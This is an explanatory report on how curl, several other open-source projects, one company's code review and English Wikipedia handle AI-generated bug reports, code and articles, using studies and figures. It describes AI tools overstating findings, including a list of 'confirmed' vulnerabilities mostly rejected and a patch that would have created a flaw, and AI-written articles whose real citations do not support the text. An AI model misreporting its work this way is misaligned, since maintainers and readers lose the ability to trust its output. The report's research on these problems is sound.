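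Since 26 October curl has handled all reports of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says this doesn't reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it and spot mistakes in the fixes before a release. Public handling gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, so the more serious ones stay private. Outsiders can now dispute an assessment while the team is making it. Previously a dissatisfied reporter had to appeal to MITRE, which settles disputes over CVE numbers. One reporter appealed in February 2026 over a bug involving internet addresses that begin with a dot. MITRE asked the curl team for its reasons three times before agreeing in June that the bug was not a vulnerability.

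### Flaws that people had missed

While the worst reports were arriving, other people were using AI to find real bugs in curl. Over the eight to ten months before May 2026, tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, and probably a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities. Much of the difference came from who checked the output before the maintainers saw it. At AISLE, the company behind the OpenSSL discoveries, skilled engineers checked the findings and wrote several dozen changes to curl themselves. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits them with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or individual had found. AISLE (2026) says one of these was the oldest security issue ever reported in curl.

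The most serious discovery came on 15 September 2026, when Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported a flaw found with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. The flaw affected uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers on one connection. A malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl kept using memory it had already released. The server could then place its own data there and, in the worst case, get curl to run it as code. Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely because it required an upload of roughly the right size and a particular pattern of memory use. He considered a crash more probable. The team still rated the flaw high severity, the first such rating since October 2023. It confirmed the report within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

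Human reviewers and older tools had checked this code for years. Stenberg says AI adds to their work by noticing when code contradicts the comment beside it or breaks a protocol's rules, and by examining versions for systems on which the team can't run its other analysers. It also finds faults that, like Heartbleed, no user has ever run into. As of May 2026, though, Stenberg had not seen an AI tool report a new type of vulnerability.

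One AI reviewer is not enough, either. In May somebody used Mythos, then Anthropic's strongest model for security review, to scan curl and sent the team a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team accepted one. Three of the others described documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. But curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, most of which were presumably in the code when Mythos scanned it. The small number of findings was therefore weak evidence that few flaws remained.

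In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 claims, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The share of vulnerabilities would have been somewhat higher a year earlier, because the team had since raised its threshold for calling a minor problem a vulnerability. Only one claim was completely wrong, and the scanner's patch for it would have replaced curl's correct code with an inferior version, creating the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

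The maintainers reached first verdicts on all 45 within days. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November, and Stenberg was considering leaving the scheme if later batches were equally trivial. He also asked readers to help with assessments and fixes, which suggests that the public was not yet doing much of the work.

In Stockholm, Stenberg quoted a calculation by the security company Contrast Security that shows how much more it can cost a business to check AI findings than to produce them. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost 315 dollars and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them all would cost 128,000 dollars, about 400 times as much as the scan, assuming half an hour per finding. Reviewing only the 1,000 findings that the scan marked as severe would still cost around 36,000 dollars.

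### How other projects limit submissions

Projects that receive AI-written code face the same imbalance. In February 2026 Rémi Verschelde, a maintainer of the Godot game engine, complained publicly that AI-written pull requests were draining and demoralising, and that the team had to second-guess every newcomer several times a day. Verschelde saw more money for maintainers as the only real remedy. Most other projects that have responded have tried to reduce or sort the submissions they receive.

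Many open-source projects ask contributors to say when they have used AI. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found AI rules for contributors in 118. They counted 60 that require disclosure, but included some with softer wording, such as the software framework Electron, which only encourages it. Disclosure excludes nobody and helps reviewers anticipate what sort of mistakes they will find. But it depends on honesty, and it stops being useful once everyone uses AI. All of the hundreds of reports that curl received in the months before late October 2026 involved AI to some extent, so a label would not have helped the team choose which to read first.

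Another 26 of the 118 policies discourage or forbid AI. The photo-storage project Immich asks people not to submit AI-generated pull requests because they tend to need a lot of back-and-forth. A ban is meant to save that time, but it also turns away people who check their AI's work carefully, and maintainers can't reliably spot people who quietly break the rule. A ban would be dangerous for security reports. If curl had refused everything found with AI, it would have refused the report of its worst flaw in three years.

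A more common rule, found in 88 of the policies, requires a person to take responsibility for the contribution. Ghostty is a program for typing commands to a computer, and its maintainers tell people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI's help. This spares reviewers from questioning someone who just passes their comments on to a chatbot. It also excludes beginners who rely on AI to write code they could not write themselves, though some of their changes may be sound. Hora and Robbes counted policies and did not measure whether the policies improved submissions or saved anyone time.

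Some projects restrict who may submit. tldraw, which makes software for drawing on a shared canvas, announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders until GitHub provided better controls. GitHub has since described its response in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. Projects can now limit pull requests to existing collaborators or switch them off. GitHub was also considering requiring contributors to first link their change to a reported issue, and adding software that ranks submissions by how well they follow a project's guidelines.

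Barring outsiders from contributing saves maintainers the most reading, but the project loses fixes from strangers, including experts who noticed a problem in their own work. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and lets each project decide whether to use them. It gives no figures on how the restrictions have affected maintainers' workload or the number of newcomers.

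Vouching keeps a project partly open to outsiders. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, built a system called Vouch, in which a trusted maintainer has to vouch for people before they can take part. Maintainers then judge a person once instead of starting afresh with every submission. The system makes it harder for capable people whom nobody in the project knows to take part, and a trusted contributor can still submit careless work. GitHub calls the system experimental, and no published study compares projects before and after they adopted it.

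curl itself has chosen a limit on quantity. It had few problems with AI-written pull requests when it ended the bounty, but their number rose steeply in the autumn of 2026, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had produced. Since October nobody may have more than two pull requests open at once. The rule slows down productive regulars as well as careless newcomers, but it applies to everyone, so the maintainers don't need to work out who used AI.

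## Code review at one company as AI multiplied its output

While curl limited how many pull requests a contributor could have open, some companies were telling their programmers to produce more. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* traces what followed, using internal company records that cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers don't name the company. It paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use.

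By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work, up from almost none. Developers active that month submitted an average of 44 pull requests each, compared with 21 in early 2025. The company had reached its target in the tenth month.

Early adopters of AI had been far more productive than other developers to begin with, so the researchers estimated how much of this growth came from AI by comparing each developer's monthly output before and after that person first used Cursor or Claude Code, the two main tools. They then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same over those months. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.2, so AI accounts for a factor of 1.25 (1.5 ÷ 1.2).

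This method assumes that without AI, adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. Adopters' output was not already growing faster in the months before they adopted AI, which supports the assumption without proving it. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 by April 2026. The rest of the doubling occurred among users and non-users alike, so the method cannot show whether AI caused it.

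The same comparison was impossible for code review because everyone got automated reviewers at about the time of the order, which left no unaffected colleagues to compare with. The review figures are therefore only trends over time, and other changes at the company may have contributed to them.

### Twice the load for each reviewer

From early 2025 to April 2026, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. Each active developer produced about twice as much, so the number of developers must also have grown by a factor of about 1.5. The load on reviewers therefore rose because AI had doubled each developer's output, even though the company added reviewers as fast as developers.

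The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Most of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a written comment. The table applies these shares to 100 pull requests at the start and 310 at the end, which assumes that the shares and the growth figure cover the same period.

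| Human review | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

People therefore commented on more pull requests, and the increase slightly exceeded the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. Reviewers were spreading about the same amount of written criticism per person over twice as many changes.

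A reviewer who approves code without commenting may still have read it carefully, for example when an automated reviewer has already raised the point they would have made. Automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments at this company. A comment doesn't prove that a person read the code, either. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers, apparently at Microsoft, in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of those who described how they used AI for reviewing, 13% sometimes posted its comments by hand without changing them.

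The survey suggests that developers were reviewing code less closely. Of those who responded, 47% said they gave a less thorough review than they wanted to more often than before AI-assisted coding arrived, and 19% said this happened less often. Keeping up with the number of reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". But only 9% of the developers invited gave usable answers, and those with strong feelings about reviewing may have been the most likely to reply.

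Some of the extra load came from authors who had not checked their own work. In the same survey, 49% said authors were now unable to explain or justify a change more often, and 26% said less often. Developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't. Developers rated a check before submission as the most helpful strategy, and Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through an AI review before asking a colleague to review their code. This would shift some of the checking back to the person who requested the code.

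Reviewers may also comment less as they get used to AI. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, although the pull requests had not become smaller. This could be automation bias or well-founded trust in agents they had come to know.

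At the company with the doubling target, review also slowed. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked at 66 hours, then fell because more changes skipped close human review. Late in the period, the company began letting automated reviewers approve some changes themselves.

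### Quality measures that stayed flat

None of this produced an obvious rise in faulty code. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and individual developers' share of reverts did not rise after they adopted AI. Developers who opened AI-labelled pull requests also did not open a disproportionate number of bug fixes afterwards.

AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They were about as likely to receive a human review and went through no more rounds of revision. This is good evidence that reviewers took AI-generated changes as seriously as other changes. But because the comparison is within each month, it can't show whether scrutiny of all code declined over time.

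Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger study, *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*. They tracked 3.52 million code changes at a large technology company, presumably their employer, Google, from April 2025 to April 2026. In C++, a language common in performance-sensitive software, AI-generated changes were typically reverted at about 0.9 times the rate of human-written ones. They also received 1.39 times as many review comments, but the median AI-generated change was 89 lines long and the median human one 33, so reviewers probably wrote fewer comments per line.

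Reverts are a narrow measure of quality, because teams mostly undo changes that fail quickly and obviously. The share of changes that are reverts can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At the company with the doubling target, the model's estimates for April 2026 imply that reverts per developer had grown by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests per developer by a factor of 1.8.

The measure of follow-up fixes is weaker still. The researchers checked whether the same author opened a bug-fix pull request in the same repository within seven days, identifying bug fixes mainly by titles and branch names. This happened after 45.5% of pull requests, too often for most of the fixes to have been repairs of the change just merged. Fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-labelled pull requests, but new features were also 4.8 points more common, which suggests that the authors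 were busier. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the excess of fixes at 0.3 points (p = 0.78).

Those two numbers imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +2.5 points. In the open-source projects that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, the gap between agents' and humans' pull requests was only 1.4 points, and a gap that small could easily have gone undetected at this company. The measure also misses any bug that somebody other than the author fixed.

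Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, which suggests more defects. The developers may have been repairing faults in new AI-generated code or getting round to old ones. The researchers could not tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. AI tools also write more uniform titles than people do, so some of the increase may come from fixes becoming easier to recognise.

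### What the missing reviews might have caught

The measures may have stayed flat because the lost human reviews had caught few serious bugs, or because automated reviewers now caught as many as those reviews had. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check the second explanation. The researchers built 1,000 review tasks from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged. The table shows how many an AI reviewer found within its first five comments.

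| AI model | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs that human reviewers missed | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 59% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 80% | 64% | 72% |

Opus 4.6 came out shortly before the company's records end. In this test, replacing the human reviewers with it would have lowered the share of bugs caught only from 50% to 48%, though some of the bugs caught would have been different. Using both would have caught 68%. The human figure is 50% because of how the researchers assembled the test, which leaves out bugs that nobody ever found.

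The results may not fully apply to the company. When Yang and colleagues added 800 tasks from two large private codebases, performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. The company's automated reviewers may also have used other models, and most of the shift away from human review came before Opus 4.6. Still, automated review probably made up for some of the lost human review, so stable revert rates don't show that the human reviews were useless.

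Human reviewers in the benchmark were worse than AI at spotting severe bugs but much better at spotting maintainability problems, which make working code hard to understand or change later. If the same holds at the company, replacing human review with automated review would do the most damage to maintainability, and reverts are least likely to reveal that kind of damage.

A company can also limit the damage by choosing carefully which changes skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer at the company rose 51% in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves changes without human review if they pass automated checks, including a prediction of how likely they are to cause an incident. The changes RADAR reviewed were reverted a third as often as other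 changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

Most of that difference could come from the selection. Adams and colleagues describe a risk model that can catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes. The other 90% would then cause incidents at about one-fourteenth the rate of the flagged changes, even if both groups got equally good reviews. The figures suggest that many changes are safe enough for human review to add little, but they don't show that automated review is as good as human review.

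### Harm that reverts would miss

Some problems with AI-generated code build up without anything breaking. The code was reverted less often, but its use of computing resources appears to have grown faster. Tran and colleagues followed thousands of C++ functions, the units into which programmers divide code, for a year. The computing power used by mostly AI-written functions grew by about 31%, compared with 25% for mostly human-written ones. Memory use grew by 36% and 25% respectively. The AI-generated code more often copied data unnecessarily and used its own loops where programmers would usually call optimised library code. The two groups of functions may have done different jobs, so AI may not explain the whole gap.

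Other faults are harder to spot because the change does what its author asked. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have disrupted the way people view their mail almost all the time. The team realised this only after merging the fix. In the survey, 40% of developers said they now encountered subtly incorrect code more often, and 26% said less often.

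Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reported much worse results in its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). It analysed two years of data from 22,000 developers at many companies, comparing each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Incidents per pull request more than tripled, and 31% more pull requests were merged without any review. These findings agree with the other evidence about the strain on reviewers but contradict the reassuring evidence about quality.

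The comparison has two serious weaknesses. AI use generally rose over time, so the comparison also reflects anything else that changed over those two years. Faros also reported only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, so any that stayed flat would be left out. AI is therefore unlikely to account for the whole increase. But the company with the doubling target supplied no incident records, so its stable revert rate can't refute the finding.

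The evidence makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, because reverts would probably have revealed one. But it doesn't show that the lost reviews had caught few problems. The available measures were too coarse to detect a moderate rise in bugs, and many of the changes were only a few months old when the records ended, too recent for slow-building problems to appear.

### Data that would settle the question

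The company could use its existing records to learn what written review used to catch, by sampling the comments people wrote before the order and counting how many led to a real bug being fixed. Experts could then examine a random mix of changes that had received a written comment, a silent approval or no human review, without knowing which was which. If the changes with no human review contained no more bugs than the others, the lost reviews probably mattered little. Incident records and the history of each line of code would help trace later failures to the pull requests that caused them.

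As with open-source projects, random assignment would give a clearer answer. The company could randomly assign pull requests to automated review alone or to automated review plus a careful human reading, then count how many in each group later needed a fix. Suppose that leaving out the human raised this share from 2.3% to 3.7%, the same gap as between human and agent pull requests in open-source projects. About 2,300 pull requests in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company averaged 7,000 a month over the period studied, so it could have collected enough within a few weeks. It would need to follow them for a year or more to see the effects on maintenance and running costs.

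## English Wikipedia's search for AI-written articles

English Wikipedia publishes first and checks afterwards, much like the Apache projects that use commit-then-review. Almost anyone can change almost any article, and readers see the change at once. Volunteers then check new edits and new articles, which they call patrolling. A patroller compares the old text with the new and leaves the change, repairs it or reverts it. Other editors who follow the article may also notice the change later.

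Software checks edits first. ClueBot NG, a bot that dates from 2010, uses machine learning to recognise likely vandalism and reverts it automatically. In the first half of 2011 it went offline four times, for days or weeks each time, and Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used the gaps as a natural experiment in *When the Levee Breaks*. Reverts took almost twice as long while the bot was down, but people and other tools eventually removed the vandalism.

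So patrollers had some spare capacity, at least for vandalism. Most vandalism is easy to recognise, since a patroller can see that a paragraph has turned into insults without checking sources. But an AI-written article can have tidy prose, sensible headings and a full set of footnotes, so a patroller who glances at it has no reason to look closer.

### Real sources that don't support the text

Wiki Education helps university instructors set Wikipedia articles as coursework. It brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, and it knows which articles they wrote. In the first half of 2025, its staff kept finding oddly placed bold words and bulleted lists, which suggested AI use. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes the audit that followed.

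The organisation's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, ran all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, about 6%. None predated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the flagged share rose each term after that. About half the staff then spent a month of the summer checking the 178 articles by hand.

They had expected invented references, but only 7% of the flagged articles (about 12) had any. More than two-thirds (at least 119) had claims that cited a real source but did not appear in it, a fault called failed verification. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

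A quick check can miss a citation that doesn't support its claim. Suppose a new article about a railway bridge states that the bridge closed for eleven months after a flood in 1953, and cites page 112 of a published history of the region's railways. A patroller can confirm within a minute that the book exists and covers the right railway. But page 112 describes the flood without mentioning the bridge, and to discover that, the patroller has to get hold of the book and check the page against the sentence. Even then, the sentence might be true, because another book may report the closure. The automated reference check that Ansari proposed for conferences would also miss the problem, since it would find the book in a catalogue and accept the citation.

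Exposing an article like this takes much less work than saving it. If nine in ten of its citations fail verification, a patroller who checks one at random has a 90% chance of finding a fault, and one who checks two has a 99% chance. But anyone who wants to keep the article has to check every sentence, which would take five hours for thirty sentences at ten minutes each. Wiki Education's staff believed they had spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the students had spent writing them. They moved recent work back to draft pages, cut other articles down to a few lines, and proposed deleting those they thought were beyond repair.

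Under Wikipedia's ordinary procedure for proposed deletion, any editor can stop the process by removing the notice from the page. Other editors did this for several articles that Wiki Education considered entirely fabricated. Wiki Education attributes these objections to Wikipedians' differing opinions about AI. Some of the objectors may also have looked quickly, seen relevant sources and concluded that the article was fine.

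Staff didn't check a sample of unflagged articles, so the audit can't show how much worse the flagged ones were than ordinary student work. In a forum discussion that ColinWright (2026) started, one reader argued that claims missing from their cited sources have always been rampant on Wikipedia and asked for the baseline rate. The audit also can't show what share of AI-written articles patrollers caught, because articles they had already deleted may be missing from the list.

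The results also come from one detector and one programme, made up mostly of students new to Wikipedia. The students used chatbots available up to mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at sticking to a source. Wiki Education warned that its findings might not hold through 2026. Its July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), still describes failed verification as frequent but doesn't give a new rate.

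### Alerts while the students were writing

In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began checking participants' edits almost as soon as they made them, instead of waiting for finished articles. Its course software ran the edits through Pangram, a detector whose makers let Wiki Education use it for free. When Pangram flagged something, the software emailed the author and alerted the staff.

Only 314 (22%) of the 1,406 alerts in those six months concerned live articles. Most came from sandboxes, the practice pages where students do early exercises such as choosing a topic and drafting an outline. Wiki Education reports that students, instructors, its own staff or other Wikipedians reverted all the flagged text in live articles. Some students reverted their own edits after getting the email.

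Wiki Education supported 6,357 new editors that autumn. About 3% set off more than one alert, and 5% set off an alert in a live article. Based on the earlier trend, staff had expected 25% to add AI text to articles. The early emails probably deterred some students, but the 25% was a projection, and new training material arrived at the same time as the alerts. Students who knew about the detector could also have disguised AI text. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to estimate how much AI text Pangram misses.

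An alert only points the staff to text that needs checking. At first, an instructor could get the text restored by finding each fact in the cited source. Many instructors tried this with work that students swore they had written themselves, and found that the facts weren't there. By July 2026, Wiki Education was asking students to do the checking, by quoting the source passage behind every claim. This is a sensible way to divide the work, because a student who really used the source should have it at hand, and the reviewer only has to compare two passages.

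By then, Pangram was flagging just above 10% of what students in the main programme wrote, down from a peak in spring 2025. Most of the flagged text was still in drafts and exercises. Wiki Education was redesigning its peer review exercise so that students look up one another's citations. In a second new exercise, students take a flagged article by an earlier participant and try to find its claims in the sources.

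### How many people are looking

Wikipedia editors who suspect that AI wrote a page can tag it with a banner that warns readers and adds the page to a clean-up list. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) collected every such tag from October 2024 to September 2026, a total of 11,882 tags on 11,780 pages.

797 editors placed tags, but the three most active placed about 70% of them. The other 794 placed roughly four each. If the top three contributed equally, two tags picked at random would come from the same person about one time in six, the same rate as if six people had shared all the tagging equally. If one of the three did more than the others, the equivalent number of people would be smaller.

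The number of people who look at suspicious pages must be larger than that, because an editor who finds nothing wrong leaves no record, and many editors revert or rewrite AI text without tagging it. The Decoder reports that WikiProject AI Cleanup, the volunteer group organising this work, has more than 200 registered members. Tagging has also begun to spread across more editors. The most active editor's share of the tags fell from 53% in June 2026 to 25% in September, while the number of people tagging in a month rose from 128 to 163.

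Even so, a few hundred people is not many for an encyclopedia with millions of articles, and the amount of AI text seems to have grown quickly. Bri, Soni and HaeB (2025), in *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away*, reported a graph of edits by accounts that administrators had blocked for using AI. The number was doubling about every 100 days, a rate that would multiply it by about twelve in a year. Some of that growth may reflect stricter enforcement, because the graph covers only people who were caught.

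Having a few prolific taggers isn't necessarily bad for quality, since someone who has examined thousands of AI-written pages will probably spot the next one sooner than a newcomer. In the formula for shared checking, *p* is high for these editors, but *a*, the chance that anyone looks at a given page, stays low. The arrangement is also fragile. When ClueBot NG went down, others could take over because most people recognise vandalism. If the most active tagger had stopped in June 2026, others would have had to do half of all tagging, and fewer people have the experience for that.

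The explanations that editors give for their tags have become shorter, as the figures from Morgenstern and colleagues show.

| Measure | Early 2026 | Late summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tags with a reason of at least four words | 63–78% (January and February) | 20–26% (August and September) |
| Tags with only a link as the reason | Almost none (before June) | 30–45% |
| Typical number of features named in a written reason | Five (January) | Two (August) |
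| Reasons that cite the AI noticeboard | Under 5% in most months to June | 53–70% (from July) |

The noticeboard is the page where members of AI Cleanup discuss suspected cases. Of the 1,801 reasons that cited it, 1,475 contained nothing else. The three most prolific taggers adopted this shorthand first, and the others followed about two months later.

A bare link resembles the silent approvals common in code review but may represent more work. The linked discussion can contain a careful examination of somebody's edits, which is better evidence than a phrase such as "promotional tone". But tags that link to the same discussion are not independent judgments. If editors conclude in one discussion that a contributor used AI and then tag forty of that person's articles, all forty tags rest on that one judgment and may all be wrong if it is. Someone who comes across several of the pages could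 easily think that many people had reached the same view separately.

Morgenstern and colleagues studied the reasons for the tags but did not check whether the tags were right, so their data can't show what share of AI-written articles were tagged or how many tags were wrong.

### Recognising AI text

Tests of detectors give some idea of how often such judgments are wrong. Pangram did well on ordinary prose in Wiki Education's programme. A research team that included Ross gave it student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch, without the dates, and it classed them all as human. It raised false alarms over bibliographies and outlines, which contain few complete sentences, until Wiki Education began removing the formatting first. Students often protested that they had only used Grammarly, a writing assistant, to correct their text. In Wiki Education's experience, Pangram never flagged small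 corrections, but it did flag text from Grammarly's more advanced writing features.

Other detectors have done much worse on the kind of help that experienced editors ask for. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested four ready-made detectors on text by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When the model was asked only to write a Wikipedia article about a given subject, every detector was right more than 93% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%, compared with 50% for guessing, when the model was given narrower tasks, such as writing a paragraph from retrieved material, summarising an article or making a biased passage neutral.

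Detectors that the researchers had trained on these tasks did better, averaging 80% to 92% except on single sentences, where they averaged about 65%. The test did not include Pangram, which might have beaten the four ready-made detectors. The result still suggests that detectors work best when someone pastes in a whole article generated from a short prompt, and worst when AI has helped with one passage. AI help with a single passage may also do less damage, since paragraphs that the model wrote from retrieved material matched the facts in the human originals much better than paragraphs it wrote from a title alone.

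Detectors are also less accurate on translated text. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which 14 detectors correctly classified 96% of texts that people had written in English, but 76% of texts that people had written in another language and a machine had translated. English Wikipedia allows AI-assisted translation from its other language editions, so a detector could flag a permitted article whose original author never used a chatbot.

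People's ability to recognise AI text varies at least as much as software's. Heavy users of AI models can recognise it about 90% of the time, while people who seldom use them do only slightly better than chance. But even a judge who is right 90% of the time can make mostly false accusations if AI text is rare. Brooks and colleagues estimated in 2024 that roughly 5% of new Wikipedia articles were AI-generated. In 1,000 articles at that rate, the judge would correctly flag 45 of the 50 AI-written ones and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 human ones, so about two-thirds of the accusations would be false.

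Editors mostly check pages they already have reason to suspect, though, rather than pages chosen at random. If AI wrote half of those, the same judge would flag 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, so only one accusation in ten would be false. A tag based on a contributor's record is therefore more trustworthy than one based on prose alone, provided the record is sound.

### Rules that make removal easier

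On Wikipedia's page about large language models (the models behind chatbots), editors describe an "informal social contract" in which contributors put real effort into their edits so that others don't have to clean up after them. That worked while writing a plausible article took longer than checking one. AI has made writing one almost effortless, but checking it takes as much time and skill as before. Since August 2025, English Wikipedia has responded by reducing what editors have to establish before removing suspected AI text.

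Deleting an article normally requires about a week of discussion. In August 2025, editors allowed administrators to delete some AI-generated articles immediately, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. An article qualified if it contained a sign that any reasonable human review would have removed. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the three signs: text addressed to the chatbot's user, implausible references to works that don't exist, and nonsensical citations. Slashdot's example of a nonsensical citation is beetle research cited in a computer science article.

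The rule was easy for contributors to follow, since anyone who read the draft before posting it would have deleted a line such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Patrollers no longer had to spend a week debating pages that the contributor hadn't read. But few of the articles in Wiki Education's audit would have shown any of the three signs, and only 7% had invented sources. The railway bridge article would have stayed because it cited a real, relevant book.

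Under a stricter guideline of 24 November 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, editors were not to use language models to create new articles from scratch. The guideline did not cover additions to existing articles, and Quartz reports that an attempt to turn it into a broader policy failed.

Opinion then shifted, and on 20 March 2026 editors accepted a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article text, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, said that reports about AI were overwhelming the editors who dealt with them, and was also worried about AI agents, which can edit around the clock. Earlier that month, a suspected agent called TomWikiAssist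 had written several articles and edited other pages.

The ban has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some after checking them, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use AI to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules.

Before the ban, an editor who doubted the sentence about the bridge needed the railway book to make a firm case against it. Now the editor only has to show that AI wrote the sentence. Contributors have to write the text themselves, and writing from sources usually means reading them. The ban also gave administrators clearer grounds for acting. In October 2025, when Bri and colleagues reported the rise in blocks for AI use, one reader asked which policy justified the blocks. Another could suggest only the speedy deletion rule, and a third pointed to general rules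 on disruptive editing.

*Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that in August 2026 editors widened speedy deletion to "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added more technical signs for recognising them. The rule now depends on the origin of the text rather than on whether anyone had reviewed it. Since 24 September the editing software has also warned people who paste in text that carries a chatbot's metadata. This check takes about the least volunteer effort of any available, because it happens before another volunteer has to read the text.

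The most far-reaching measure is Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. Once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI, they may assume that a whole series of that person's contributions breaks the rules and revert the edits without reviewing each one. If the person is the only significant author of an article, editors can nominate it for deletion. If nobody objects within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the nomination meets the requirements and deletes the page.

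The guideline is meant for contributors who are blocked or hardly edit any more. A blocked contributor must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal can be under way. The contributions must also match the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely AI-generated. Anyone who removes them must link to the discussion that established this. Wikipedia already had a similar procedure for people who repeatedly copied text from copyrighted works.

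Any editor can restore the material but must then take responsibility for it and closely review all of it, including the sources. This addresses a problem Wiki Education ran into in 2025, when objectors could save a fabricated article by removing a notice. An objector now has to do the five hours of checking, or at least vouch for having done it.

The work of checking doesn't always go back to the person who made it necessary, however. Someone who is blocked or has lost interest won't return to the library, so in practice another volunteer has to check the text, or it disappears along with whatever was accurate in it. But under the guideline, nobody has to spend five hours on a page that no one wants to keep. The curl project set a blunter limit by capping the number of pull requests a person could have open, but Wikipedia has millions of pages and no maintainer who decides on each submission.

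### False accusations and accurate text

The rules can hurt people who did nothing wrong. In the online discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years on Wikipedia describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article. Wikipedia's arbitration committee dismissed the editor's complaint, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, rejected another without giving a reason. The same editor points to a dispute over the article on Fern Cave, a site in California that is culturally important to the Modoc people. The article's author had to deny four times that they had used AI. Another editor hid text in the discussion page to catch anyone who pasted the conversation into a chatbot, but it did not catch the author.

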